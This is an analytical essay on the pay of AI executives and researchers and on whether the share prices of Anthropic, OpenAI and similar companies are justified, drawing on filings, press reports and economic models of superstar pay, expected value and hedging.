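Musk draws no salary, and he gets nothing if Tesla misses every target. But the targets vary widely in difficulty. Tesla had delivered about 8 million vehicles by the time of the award, so it can reach 20 million by selling 1.2 million a year for ten years, well below the 1.8 million it sold in 2024. Meeting that target and one other while the company was worth $2.5 trillion would earn Musk about $26 billion after the deduction. The board can also count a product target as met if an outside event, such as a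 war or a change in the law, interfered.

Musk probably did not need the award as an incentive. He already owned about 13% of Tesla, so a rise in its market value from $1.1 trillion to $8.5 trillion would have made him more than $900 billion richer without it. He said he wanted more voting power before the company built large numbers of robots, which makes the award as much a transfer of control as a payment for work.

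SpaceX gave Musk two further awards in the months before its June 2026 listing, totalling 1.3 billion restricted shares. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that both depend on the company's market value. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centres in space. If Musk met every target, the awards would be worth $650 billion to $700 billion, or $500 to $540 a share.

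These awards are weak evidence of when Tesla's or SpaceX's directors expect superintelligence. A board can promise a trillion dollars for an outcome it thinks very unlikely, because shareholders pay only if it happens, and by then they would be far richer themselves.

### Anthropic's founders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $18 million for 2025, and his sister Daniela, its president, received $16.4 million. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) compares this with an average of $22.8 million for the chief executives of S&P 500 companies, excluding Tesla. Each sibling received a salary of $654,167 and about $13 million in stock and options, as valued in the company's accounts. Gerut calculates that the same stock and options would be worth $330 million at a $2 trillion valuation. The accounts use the value on the day of the grant, which is a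 poor guide to later worth when a share price rises as quickly as Anthropic's did.

In 2026 the company doubled each sibling's salary to $1.4 million and gave each of them about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million share units. Gerut estimates that each sibling's options and units would be worth $505 million at the same $2 trillion valuation.

Even these grants are small next to the shares the founders already had. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists each founder's holding on 30 September, taken from the company's share filing. Press estimates of their wealth range from about $14 billion to $30 billion each, mostly because journalists multiplied nearly the same number of shares by different prices. The table uses the spring 2026 funding round price, the listing price and the 3 December closing price.

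| Holder | Shares | At $58.90 | At $83 | At $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown (largest stake) | 244.2 million | $14.4 billion | $20.3 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Dario Amodei | 240.6 million | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion | $29.1 billion |
| Sam McCandlish (smallest stake) | 231.8 million | $13.7 billion | $19.2 billion | $28.1 billion |
| All seven founders | 1.69 billion | $99 billion | $140 billion | $204 billion |

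The table slightly overstates the founders' wealth because it doesn't subtract what they must pay to exercise their options, but options make up less than 1% of each holding. The founders may also have sold some shares in the listing, but all sellers combined received only about $2 billion, so any such sales can't have changed the totals by much more than 1%.

Between the listing and 3 December, Dario Amodei's stake gained about $9.2 billion, more than 500 times his 2025 pay. Annual pay is therefore almost irrelevant to what Anthropic's founders stand to win or lose from AI. They received large stakes when the company had no product, and investors later bid up the value of each stake to $29 billion, an amount nobody had set out to pay them.

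All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would be worth $112 billion at the listing price and $163 billion at the early December price. The pledges aren't legally binding, though Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into charitable funds. The founders would keep voting control even after giving the stock away. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by the founders' own company, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust elects the majority of the board.

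### Staff shares at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of stock at the listing price, or $44 million each on average, according to Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee…*. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. The average probably overstates what employees could keep. The $232 billion nearly equals the full value of all the options and share units in the prospectus. That value includes shares that staff have yet to earn and does not subtract the price of exercising options. A few hundred very large holdings also pull the average far above what a typical recent hire has.

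Anthropic worries about the effect of so much money. It has started asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). The question is hard to use as a test because candidates can guess the answer Anthropic wants, although one still admitted they would not be happy.

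OpenAI's stock pay grew more than fivefold in 2024 to $4.4 billion, which The Information reported was more than the company's revenue that year. OpenAI could not have paid that in cash without raising much more money. When Meta began recruiting OpenAI's staff, OpenAI's chief research officer told employees that executives were "recalibrating" pay, so Meta's offers also raised pay for employees who stayed.

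Altman holds no OpenAI shares, and the organisation's tax return for 2023 put his pay at $76,001. In October 2026 he told Vanity Fair that if OpenAI's share price dropped after a listing, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). That is easier for him to say than for his staff, whose savings depend on the share price. But he has money in other companies that could benefit from the boom, including the fusion developer Helion, so he is not financially neutral about AI.

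### Why one researcher might be worth so much

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains how small differences in talent can lead to enormous differences in pay. A singer can sell recordings to millions of people at little extra cost, and two mediocre singers are no substitute for the best one, so someone slightly better than the rest can take most of the market. A slightly better surgeon earns only somewhat more, because surgeons operate on one patient at a time. AI research is closer to singing, because a better training method works on every chip a company owns.

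Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier (2008) applied similar reasoning to chief executives in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*. In their model, a manager's talent raises a company's value by a percentage, so the same talent is worth more at a larger company, and the largest companies outbid the others for the best people. With the values they favour, the model gives:

pay = constant × (size of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (size of the manager's own company)^(1/3)

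Chief executive pay doubles if every large company doubles in size, but if only one company doubles, its pay rises by 26%, because its rivals can't bid any more than before. Tiny differences in talent can produce very unequal pay. Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by just 0.016%, or $160 million at a company worth $1 trillion.

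Their theory has critics. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks (2010) found that American executives' pay hardly rose between the 1940s and the 1970s, although companies grew much larger. Others argue that chief executives get high pay because they influence the boards that set it. That objection is serious in Musk's case but weak for a researcher such as Deitke, who had no influence over Meta's board and was bargaining with a stranger.

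If an AI company spends $50 billion a year on computing and one researcher makes it 1% more productive, the company gains about $500 million a year. A 0.125% improvement would cover Deitke's reported package of $62.5 million a year, and a 0.5% improvement would cover the disputed maximum for Tulloch of $250 million a year.

The 1% figure is the weakest part of this calculation. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If 2,000 people across the industry had contributed equally to that progress, each would have added about 0.05% a year. A researcher who added 1% would be contributing twenty times as much. Such people may exist, since a few ideas account for much of the progress in the field, but an employer can't reliably identify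 them in advance. If one in five expensive recruits adds 1% and the rest add nothing, the expected gain is $100 million a year per recruit. That still covers Deitke's pay but not Tulloch's maximum.

The star's value also depends on who else the company could hire. If the next-best person would have delivered a 0.9% improvement, the star adds only $50 million a year. Valuing the star's improvement at $500 million assumes that more computing is worth what it costs. The improvement would be worth more than that to a company short of chips, and perhaps very little to one that had built too many data centres.

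If a researcher finds a better method and leaves after seven months, the employer keeps using the method, so the money spent on the researcher was not necessarily wasted. But the researcher may take what they learned to a rival, even without taking any documents, and the company's advantage may then last months instead of years.

A large package can also raise or lower the cost of employing other people. Amy Anton, who recruits AI specialists for the venture capital firm Lightspeed, said that a famous hire attracts others but warned that existing staff may feel undervalued (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*, 2025). If 3,000 colleagues each get a $100,000 raise as a result, the company pays another $300 million a year, more than the star costs.

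The example makes packages of $50 million to $100 million a year look defensible for a few people at the largest companies. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, reached a similar view by considering Meta's 2024 profit of $62.4 billion. He said that someone who could raise that profit by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million, but that nobody knew whether AI would be that transformational.

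### What the offers reveal about companies' expectations

Meta's leaders seem to believe in superintelligence. Wang said in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026). But people who run superintelligence laboratories have obvious reasons to say so, and the length of the contracts is mixed evidence. A company that expected AI to take over AI research within two or three years would pay heavily at first and avoid promising much for later. WIRED's account of $100 million in the first year fits that pattern, but an offer lasting six years or more does not, since the researcher's skills might be obsolete for half of that time.

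The value of scarce skill explains the offers without any such belief. Meta expects capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. A researcher on $75 million a year, the yearly average of the largest package WIRED reported, costs less than 0.06% of that. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told Wang late in 2025 that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". A company that has decided to spend over $100 billion has good reason to pay a great deal for people who might prevent that money from being wasted. The packages therefore add little evidence about superintelligence beyond what data-centre spending already provides.

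Some commentators suspected that Meta wanted to keep researchers away from its rivals. The Independent argued that one advantage of even a billion-dollar hire is that nobody else can employ him. Meta's pursuit of Thinking Machines Lab gives this some support. After Mira Murati refused to sell the company, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. By April 2026 five of its founding group had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). These departures weakened a competitor, but hiring people to keep them from rivals makes less sense as a general strategy. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so Meta could keep people away from OpenAI only for as long as they chose to stay. Meta also gave Yu and Tulloch important work, which would have been unnecessary if it only wanted to stop others from hiring them.

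Paying in shares may have made the offers feel cheaper than they were. Managers who think their company's shares are overpriced will see them as a cheap way to pay staff. Managers who expect superintelligence to multiply the company's profits should think the shares are worth far more than their price, and so prefer to pay in cash. Heavy use of stock is therefore slight evidence against explaining the offers by a belief in superintelligence, at least at a company that could afford cash, as Meta could. The evidence is much weaker for OpenAI, which lacked the cash. Start-ups without highly valued shares could not match such pay, which Fortune (2026) cites as one of the likely reasons they struggled to keep researchers.

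More detail about the contracts would help to separate these explanations. Large cash payments for work over the next two years would suggest that the company expected rapid progress, while shares that vest over a decade would suggest an ordinary effort to keep good staff. If a company had paid people well and given them little to do, that would be strong evidence that it wanted to keep rivals from hiring them.

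How much of their stock employees sell is evidence of what they expect. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion, out of a maximum of $10.3 billion that the company had authorised. A year later, the shares employees kept had more than doubled in value on paper. Anthropic allowed staff other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and will let them sell another 35% after it reports its 2026 results. At the price on 3 December, that 35% would be worth about $118 billion. Heavy selling would be hard to interpret, because anyone with $44 million in a single company has good reason to sell some of it. If most employees kept nearly all their stock, that would be much clearer evidence that they expected the price to keep rising.

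## The view that prices are a reasonable bet on transformative AI

People who think AI shares are a reasonable bet usually start from the total wages paid worldwide. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all paid work, estimated in its April 2025 launch announcement that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and called the market "absurdly large". The estimate is about right, since world output is roughly $120 trillion a year and the International Labour Organization calculates that a little over half of the world's income goes to labour. No company's yearly sales have ever reached 2% of $60 trillion.

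Suppose an AI company were worth $20 trillion, about 13 times Anthropic's fully diluted valuation at its listing. At 20 times yearly profit, a common ratio for large established companies, it would have to earn $1 trillion a year. With a 30% profit margin, that would take sales of $3.3 trillion. If customers paid a fifth of the wages they saved, the company's models would have to do work that people are now paid about $17 trillion a year to do, or 28% of all paid work. The share needed depends heavily on how much the company can charge, and if customers paid half of the wages they saved, it would fall to 11%.

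Believers think transformative AI could arrive within years because AI can speed up AI research. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps its makers build a better model, which then does more of the work on the next one. This process would become recursive self-improvement if AI eventually designed and trained its own successors without people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated researchers might fit a decade of progress in training methods into a year or less. He then started an investment fund based on his forecasts, and by 2025 the fund had raised more than $1.5 billion.

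The investor Andrew Kang calls AI "the largest upside risk the world has ever seen" and asks how much "the embedded call option of the singularity" is worth. The singularity usually means a point at which AI improves so fast that the economy changes beyond recognition. Someone who buys a call option, like someone who buys a share, can lose only what they paid, but their possible gain has no limit.

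Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a team can write far more code without making discoveries faster. Anthropic adds that recursive self-improvement has not happened yet, is not inevitable and would need enough computing power. A laboratory short of chips can't test ideas faster, even if its models produce more of them.

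### What companies tell investors

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it captured every possible sale, exceeded $30 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, explains that Anthropic based the figure on all the work AI models could do. The figure would be half of Mechanize's estimate of the world's wages. SpaceX put its own total addressable market at $28.5 trillion.

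Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's $30 trillion market estimate absurd because the US economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. His comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic sells worldwide and nobody expects it to win every sale. A more serious problem is that the estimate values work at roughly today's wages. Once several companies sell AI that can do a job, the price of that AI will fall towards the cost of running the chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* points out that companies have stretched such estimates until the figures "stopped constraining anything". Uber claimed a market of $6 trillion in 2019, and its 2024 revenue was about $44 billion, or 0.7% of that market. The same percentage of $30 trillion is $220 billion, close to the $200 billion in yearly sales that Anthropic reportedly hopes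 to reach by the end of the decade.

Anthropic's prospectus, for which the company is legally liable, matters more than a market estimate. Mowshowitz reads the original October filing as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Passages quoted elsewhere support part of this reading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports Anthropic's statement that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research".

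The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic went further on 2 November, adding a warning to its risk factors that it might soon reach what its own safety policy defines as dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of progress. Anthropic based the warning on internal measurements and on what it expected of its next models, and said that no existing model had met that definition. It also admitted that it had previously noticed large increases in the speed of its research only after they had happened.

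These passages show that AI already does much of Anthropic's research and that the company expects it to do more, but not that the company plans full recursive self-improvement. In the same amendment, Anthropic said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, and that it was considering changing its safety policy to guarantee this. The claim that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals is based on Mowshowitz's interpretation.

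Companies also list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning does them little harm if the event never happens, and this one also serves as advertising. But Anthropic cited internal measurements, which it would be reckless to invent in a prospectus. The warning is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's managers expect faster research, but much weaker evidence that they expect the profits that would justify a $20 trillion valuation.

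Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's shareholders in October 2025 that the company would build computing capacity early to be ready if superintelligence arrived soon. If it took longer, he said, Meta would use the spare capacity in its existing business, and at worst it would slow construction until demand caught up. Meta's plan is safer than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because its advertising business can use some of the chips if the bet fails. A few months earlier, Zuckerberg had written that Meta's AI systems were beginning to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably.

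OpenAI has said similar things mostly to the general public. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman called the company "a superintelligence research company" and described the help its researchers already got from AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". OpenAI's best-known statement to investors is much less encouraging. For years it advised them to regard their money as something like a donation, because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Its early investors also accepted a cap on their returns, which OpenAI removed when it restructured in October 2025.

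### An expected-value example

Suppose a company has some chance of being worth $20 trillion because of transformative AI, and is otherwise worth $0.5 trillion as an ordinary, successful business. The value of the bet is each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. At a 5% chance:

0.05 × $20 trillion + 0.95 × $0.5 trillion = $1.475 trillion

The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation ignores discounting.

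| Chance of the $20 trillion outcome | Expected value | Loss for a buyer at that price if it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.70 trillion | 28% |
| 5% | $1.48 trillion | 66% |
| 10% | $2.45 trillion | 80% |

Each percentage point of probability that transformative AI makes Anthropic a lot of money adds $195 billion to the company's estimated value. At 5%, the estimate is close to Anthropic's fully diluted valuation of $1.51 trillion at its offer price of $83 a share. A buyer can therefore consider that price fair while thinking that transformative AI will probably never make Anthropic much money. That buyer should also expect a 95% chance of losing about two thirds of the investment.

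Discounting makes the bet worse. If the $20 trillion is ten years away and investors require a return of 10% a year, it is worth $7.7 trillion today. With the ordinary business still worth $0.5 trillion now, a 5% chance gives a value of $0.86 trillion, and the chance would have to be about 13.5% to bring the value back to $1.475 trillion. People who expect the breakthrough within two or three years can largely ignore discounting, which is one reason forecasts of recursive self-improvement affect the price so much.

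The 5% has to combine the chance that transformative AI arrives with the chances that this company is one of the winners and that its shareholders keep the profits. If AI has a 25% chance of transforming the economy soon, the company has a 40% chance of leading when it does, and shareholders then have a 50% chance of keeping most of the gain, the combined chance is 5%. Someone who is sure that AI will transform the economy but accepts the other two figures would still get only 20%. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture firm Backed VC, told Nolan that this wave would produce the largest companies ever, and that many start-ups now valued in the billions "are going to go to zero".

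### Who would keep the gains

Competition is the most obvious threat to shareholders. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios judged that AI was unlikely to be a winner-take-all market and noted that some corporate customers were already looking at cheaper models. Brunicki also expects pressure from specialised products that other firms build on open models.

The historical record also gives reason for doubt. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If AI created $60 trillion of value a year and AI companies kept the same share, the whole industry would earn $1.3 trillion in profit. At 20 times profit, all AI companies together would be worth about $26 trillion, and a single company would need about three quarters of that to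 be worth $20 trillion.

Believers reply that AI could be different because the leading laboratory can use its best model to extend its lead, and a rival with a cheaper, weaker model can't catch up by cutting prices. That could happen, but Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus counts against it, because if Anthropic would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, it must expect at least one of them to achieve it. Two companies with self-improving AI might still compete away most of their profits. A shortage of chips would protect profits better, since a company can charge high prices while no rival has the capacity to undercut it, though some of that profit would go to chipmakers.

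Governments could also take a large part of the gain. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's filing. The US government has already acted against the company. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September.

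A tax would reduce the value of the bet less than a seizure would. If a special tax took half of the $20 trillion, the 5% bet would still be worth $0.98 trillion. A seizure would leave only the $0.475 trillion from the ordinary outcome, unless the government paid compensation. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, but owners and officials could disagree widely about what a company on the verge of superintelligence was worth.

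Even without government action, Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could cite that duty if they kept prices low or delayed a profitable model. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the company advocated a pause in AI development, but only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms. A pause would delay investors' returns, and a long one would greatly reduce the present value of those returns.

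OpenAI's old warning raises the problem that shares may be of little use after superintelligence. Machines might make most goods nearly free, a new political order might ignore old property claims, or everyone might be dead. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Even so, the LessWrong post *In hindsight, the answer here was "buy NVIDIA call options"* suggests that money might give people an advantage during the transition that lasts long afterwards. This is a reasonable argument for owning some assets, and land, energy and chips would also stay scarce for a while, even if machines became very capable.

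A more general reply is that if money becomes worthless, every investment fails, so an investor choosing between AI shares and other assets can ignore that outcome. This reasoning works for choosing between investments, but it doesn't justify saving instead of spending. It also means that the 5% must exclude cases where the company succeeds but its shares are worthless.

### Estimating the odds

There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a probability, so investors have to guess, and a small change in the guess can justify almost any price. In the example above, Anthropic's low in the week of 23 November implies a 4.3% chance of the $20 trillion outcome, and its close on 3 December implies 8.7%, so the implied probability doubled in under two weeks. In *Pascal's wager for AI*, the entrepreneur Andrew (2025) recommends owning the power and computing that superintelligence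 would need. This bet has the same weakness as Pascal's argument for believing in God, because a large enough prize makes it attractive at any probability above zero.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work backwards from what companies spend. They calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive for the investment forecast for 2027 to break even. From share prices, they estimate a roughly 4% chance each year of another jump after 2030. Their method assumes that companies invest rationally and that share prices are sensible, so it can show what investors would have to believe but not whether they are right. A 2.7-fold jump in one sector is also a much smaller change than AI doing most paid work. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) look for investors' expectations in the bond market instead.

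### AI shares as insurance

People may also have good reason to pay more for AI shares than the expected profits are worth. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though it costs more than the average payout, because the money arrives when they need it most. A worker whose job AI might replace could buy AI shares for the same reason. Financial Samurai's personal-finance article *The Main Way To Save Your Children From AI* advises parents to estimate when AI will eliminate their jobs, or when their children will enter the job market, and to aim to have one to ten years of basic living expenses in AI investments by then.

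Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models this motive. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a typical household faces a small chance each year of a singularity that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the household's share of it. The household's consumption therefore falls to 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of what it was. The household can buy shares in listed AI companies, but it can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet, so it can't insure itself fully.

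In the model, AI shares pay 15% of all dividends at first and 32% after a singularity. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level and other companies' dividends to 1.2 times theirs. The household is poorer after the singularity, so each extra dollar is worth more to it, by a factor of 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2, with the risk aversion Chen assumes. The table gives the resulting share prices as multiples of yearly dividends, leaving out any risk of extinction.

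| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |

Most of the difference comes from the household's fear of being poor, not from the faster growth of AI dividends. If the household's consumption rose by 50% along with the economy, Chen's formula would give a ratio of only about 1.04 at a 1% yearly chance. The insurance motive also lowers the probability required in the earlier example. A buyer who values a dollar three times as much if AI succeeds would pay $1.475 trillion for that company at a chance of about 1.7% instead of 5%.

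Anything that makes the insurance less useful reduces the premium. If a fifth of singularities cause extinction, the ratio at a 1% yearly chance drops from 2.0 to 1.7, because nobody survives those cases to collect. Government support for displaced workers would also reduce the premium. Chen considers an extreme case in which the economy grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the owners of AI capital would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if the government wasted 27% of the money. The owners would still have more than 20 times what they started with, so a bet on AI could still be profitable under a heavy tax if growth is that fast.

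AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper, and he warns in a preface that one of its results, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as written. That error does not affect the share prices above. A more serious problem is that the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine tenths of household-owned shares, and many of them depend much less on wages than the worker in Chen's argument. They may become richer when AI succeeds, in which case AI shares add to their risks instead of insuring them.

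Wachter and Wachter's model, in which wages adjust smoothly, gives the opposite result to Chen's. In the model, shares pay off when people are already doing well, so investors demand about 3 percentage points more in yearly return over safe assets than they otherwise would. This lowers the price they will pay for a given profit.

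## The view that ordinary business growth justifies the prices

Some investors defend the share prices without forecasting superintelligence. They argue that AI companies already have large sales, which are growing faster than those of any earlier company of similar size. The best-known example of this view is Damodaran's $1.48 trillion valuation of Anthropic. According to 金融界, he assumed revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036 and an operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) of a little over 27%.

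A calculation much simpler than his gives a similar answer:

- A 27% margin on $1 trillion is $270 billion of operating profit, or about $203 billion after tax at 25%.
- At 20 times profit, the company would be worth about $4.1 trillion in 2036.
- Discounted at 10% a year for ten years, that is $1.56 trillion today.

With revenue of $200 billion, his worst case, the same steps give only $0.3 trillion. To reach $1 trillion in annual revenue, Anthropic would have to grow by about 29% a year from its October run rate of $81 billion. Amazon's sales grew almost that fast between 2010 and 2020, by 27% a year, but they started at $34 billion. No company has yet had $1 trillion in annual sales.

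Many of Anthropic's investors were more optimistic than Damodaran. Six backers told the Financial Times in August that they expected the company to list at $2 trillion. Dina (2026) calculated in *Anthropic IPO* that this was 43 times Anthropic's last disclosed run rate of $47 billion, a lower multiple than some listed AI shares already had. By the end of October, $2 trillion was 25 times the run rate. If the run rate keeps growing that fast, it will make up for overpaying by half within months.

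### How the growth compares with earlier companies

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about twelve times its revenue a year earlier. The table shows how fast four other companies were growing when their quarterly revenue was about the same size.

| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | late 2011 | $17.4 billion | 35% |
| Meta (then Facebook) | late 2018 | $16.9 billion | 30% |
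| Tesla | late 2021 | $17.7 billion | 65% |
| Nvidia | August to October 2023 | $18.1 billion | 206% |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about 1,100% |

Nvidia is the closest precedent, and its revenue kept growing quickly afterwards. But that growth came from the same AI boom, so it isn't evidence of how such growth holds up once a boom ends. Moderna is a less encouraging comparison, because its Covid vaccine raised its revenue from $0.8 billion in 2020 to $18.5 billion in 2021, but by 2024 revenue had fallen to $3.2 billion. Companies are unlikely to lose interest in AI that writes their software as quickly as people lost interest in Covid boosters, but they could easily switch to another supplier.

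### Anthropic's revenue, profit and cash

Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The next table compares its 2026 quarterly results with OpenAI's. Adjusted profit excludes share-based pay and, for Anthropic, some charitable contributions. OpenAI has not published its exact definition.

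| 2026 | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic operating profit | Anthropic adjusted profit | OpenAI revenue | OpenAI adjusted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | –$1.7 billion | –$0.6 billion | $5.7 billion | about –$7.0 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.2 billion | $6.7 billion | –$10.1 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $10.0 billion | –$10.9 billion |

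The Anthropic columns come from its share filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A few missing figures are calculated by subtraction or from the reported margins. OpenAI's figures come from press reports. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* repeats The Information's figures for the first quarter, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives those for the other two quarters.

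US rules require a prospectus to contain audited accounts for full years, but not for the quarters since then. Anthropic's 2025 results are therefore more reliable than its 2026 results, which contain most of the growth. The company is still legally liable for both.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs far more than capacity reserved for years. However, it recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge it would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter. This figure is a fairer guide to the business than the reported loss, because a donation match this large is unlikely to recur every quarter. It is also fairer than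 the adjusted profit, which excludes pay in shares, a real cost to shareholders.

An 8% margin is far below the 27% that Damodaran assumes. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter, so slower growth in research and staff costs would have to close most of the gap. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes argues that Anthropic needs to raise its margins fast.

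Anthropic has enough cash for now. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line, and the listing then added about $117.6 billion before fees. But roughly $70 billion of its compute commitments fall due within a year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

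### Why Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was one of the largest any company has ever reported for six months. Of the $80.7 billion, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which let the lender take shares instead of repayment. The notes that Amazon held at the listing convert at about $3.37 a share, and $100 of them shows how the charge arises:

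1. The $100 note converts into 29.7 shares, whatever a share is worth by then.
2. In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic's shares at roughly $25 each, so the note was worth about $740.
3. In May they paid $58.90 a share, so it was worth about $1,750.
4. Anthropic counts the note as a debt. When the debt grows by about $1,000, the company has to record a loss of $1,000, though it has paid nobody anything.

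Amazon's notes convert into 1.84 billion shares, so a rise of $34 a share adds more than $60 billion to the debt, which is most of the charge. Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that a smaller charge of the same kind made up $34 billion of a $42 billion net loss in 2025.

Subtracting the charge from the half-year loss leaves $8.3 billion. Damodaran describes about this amount as Anthropic's operating loss, but the operating loss in the filing was $693 million. The other $7.6 billion came from items outside the running of the business.

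Mowshowitz dismisses the charge because the notes are "de facto converted". He is right that the charge doesn't show whether Claude makes money. But the notes did cost the other shareholders a great deal, because they let Amazon buy shares at $3.37 when the public later paid $83. The fully diluted share count already includes Amazon's shares, so an investor who uses that count and also lowers the company's valuation for the charge subtracts the same cost twice.

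Cape Fear Advisors point out that investors who hold such notes gain what the company loses. A rising Anthropic share price can therefore make these investors' own businesses look more profitable than they are. Notes worth 1.55 billion shares remained after the listing. If Anthropic keeps accounting for them the same way, every $10 rise in its share price will add about $15.5 billion to its reported losses.

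### OpenAI sells less and loses much more

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It spent $34 billion in 2025, for an operating loss of about $21 billion. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts the net loss at about $38.5 billion, based on leaked audited documents that the Financial Times verified, but Cape Fear Advisors give $60.4 billion. The operating loss is the safer figure, since both accounts agree on the spending and much of the remaining net loss comes from revalued securities, as at Anthropic.

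In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, even on the adjusted measure. That was down from $1.50 in the second quarter, because revenue grew by almost 50% and costs by about 24%. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would break even after about four more quarters, but it would then need revenue of around $50 billion a quarter, five times its present level. It expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026*, 2026), compared with a reported $8.5 billion for 2025 (Blake, *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, 2026).

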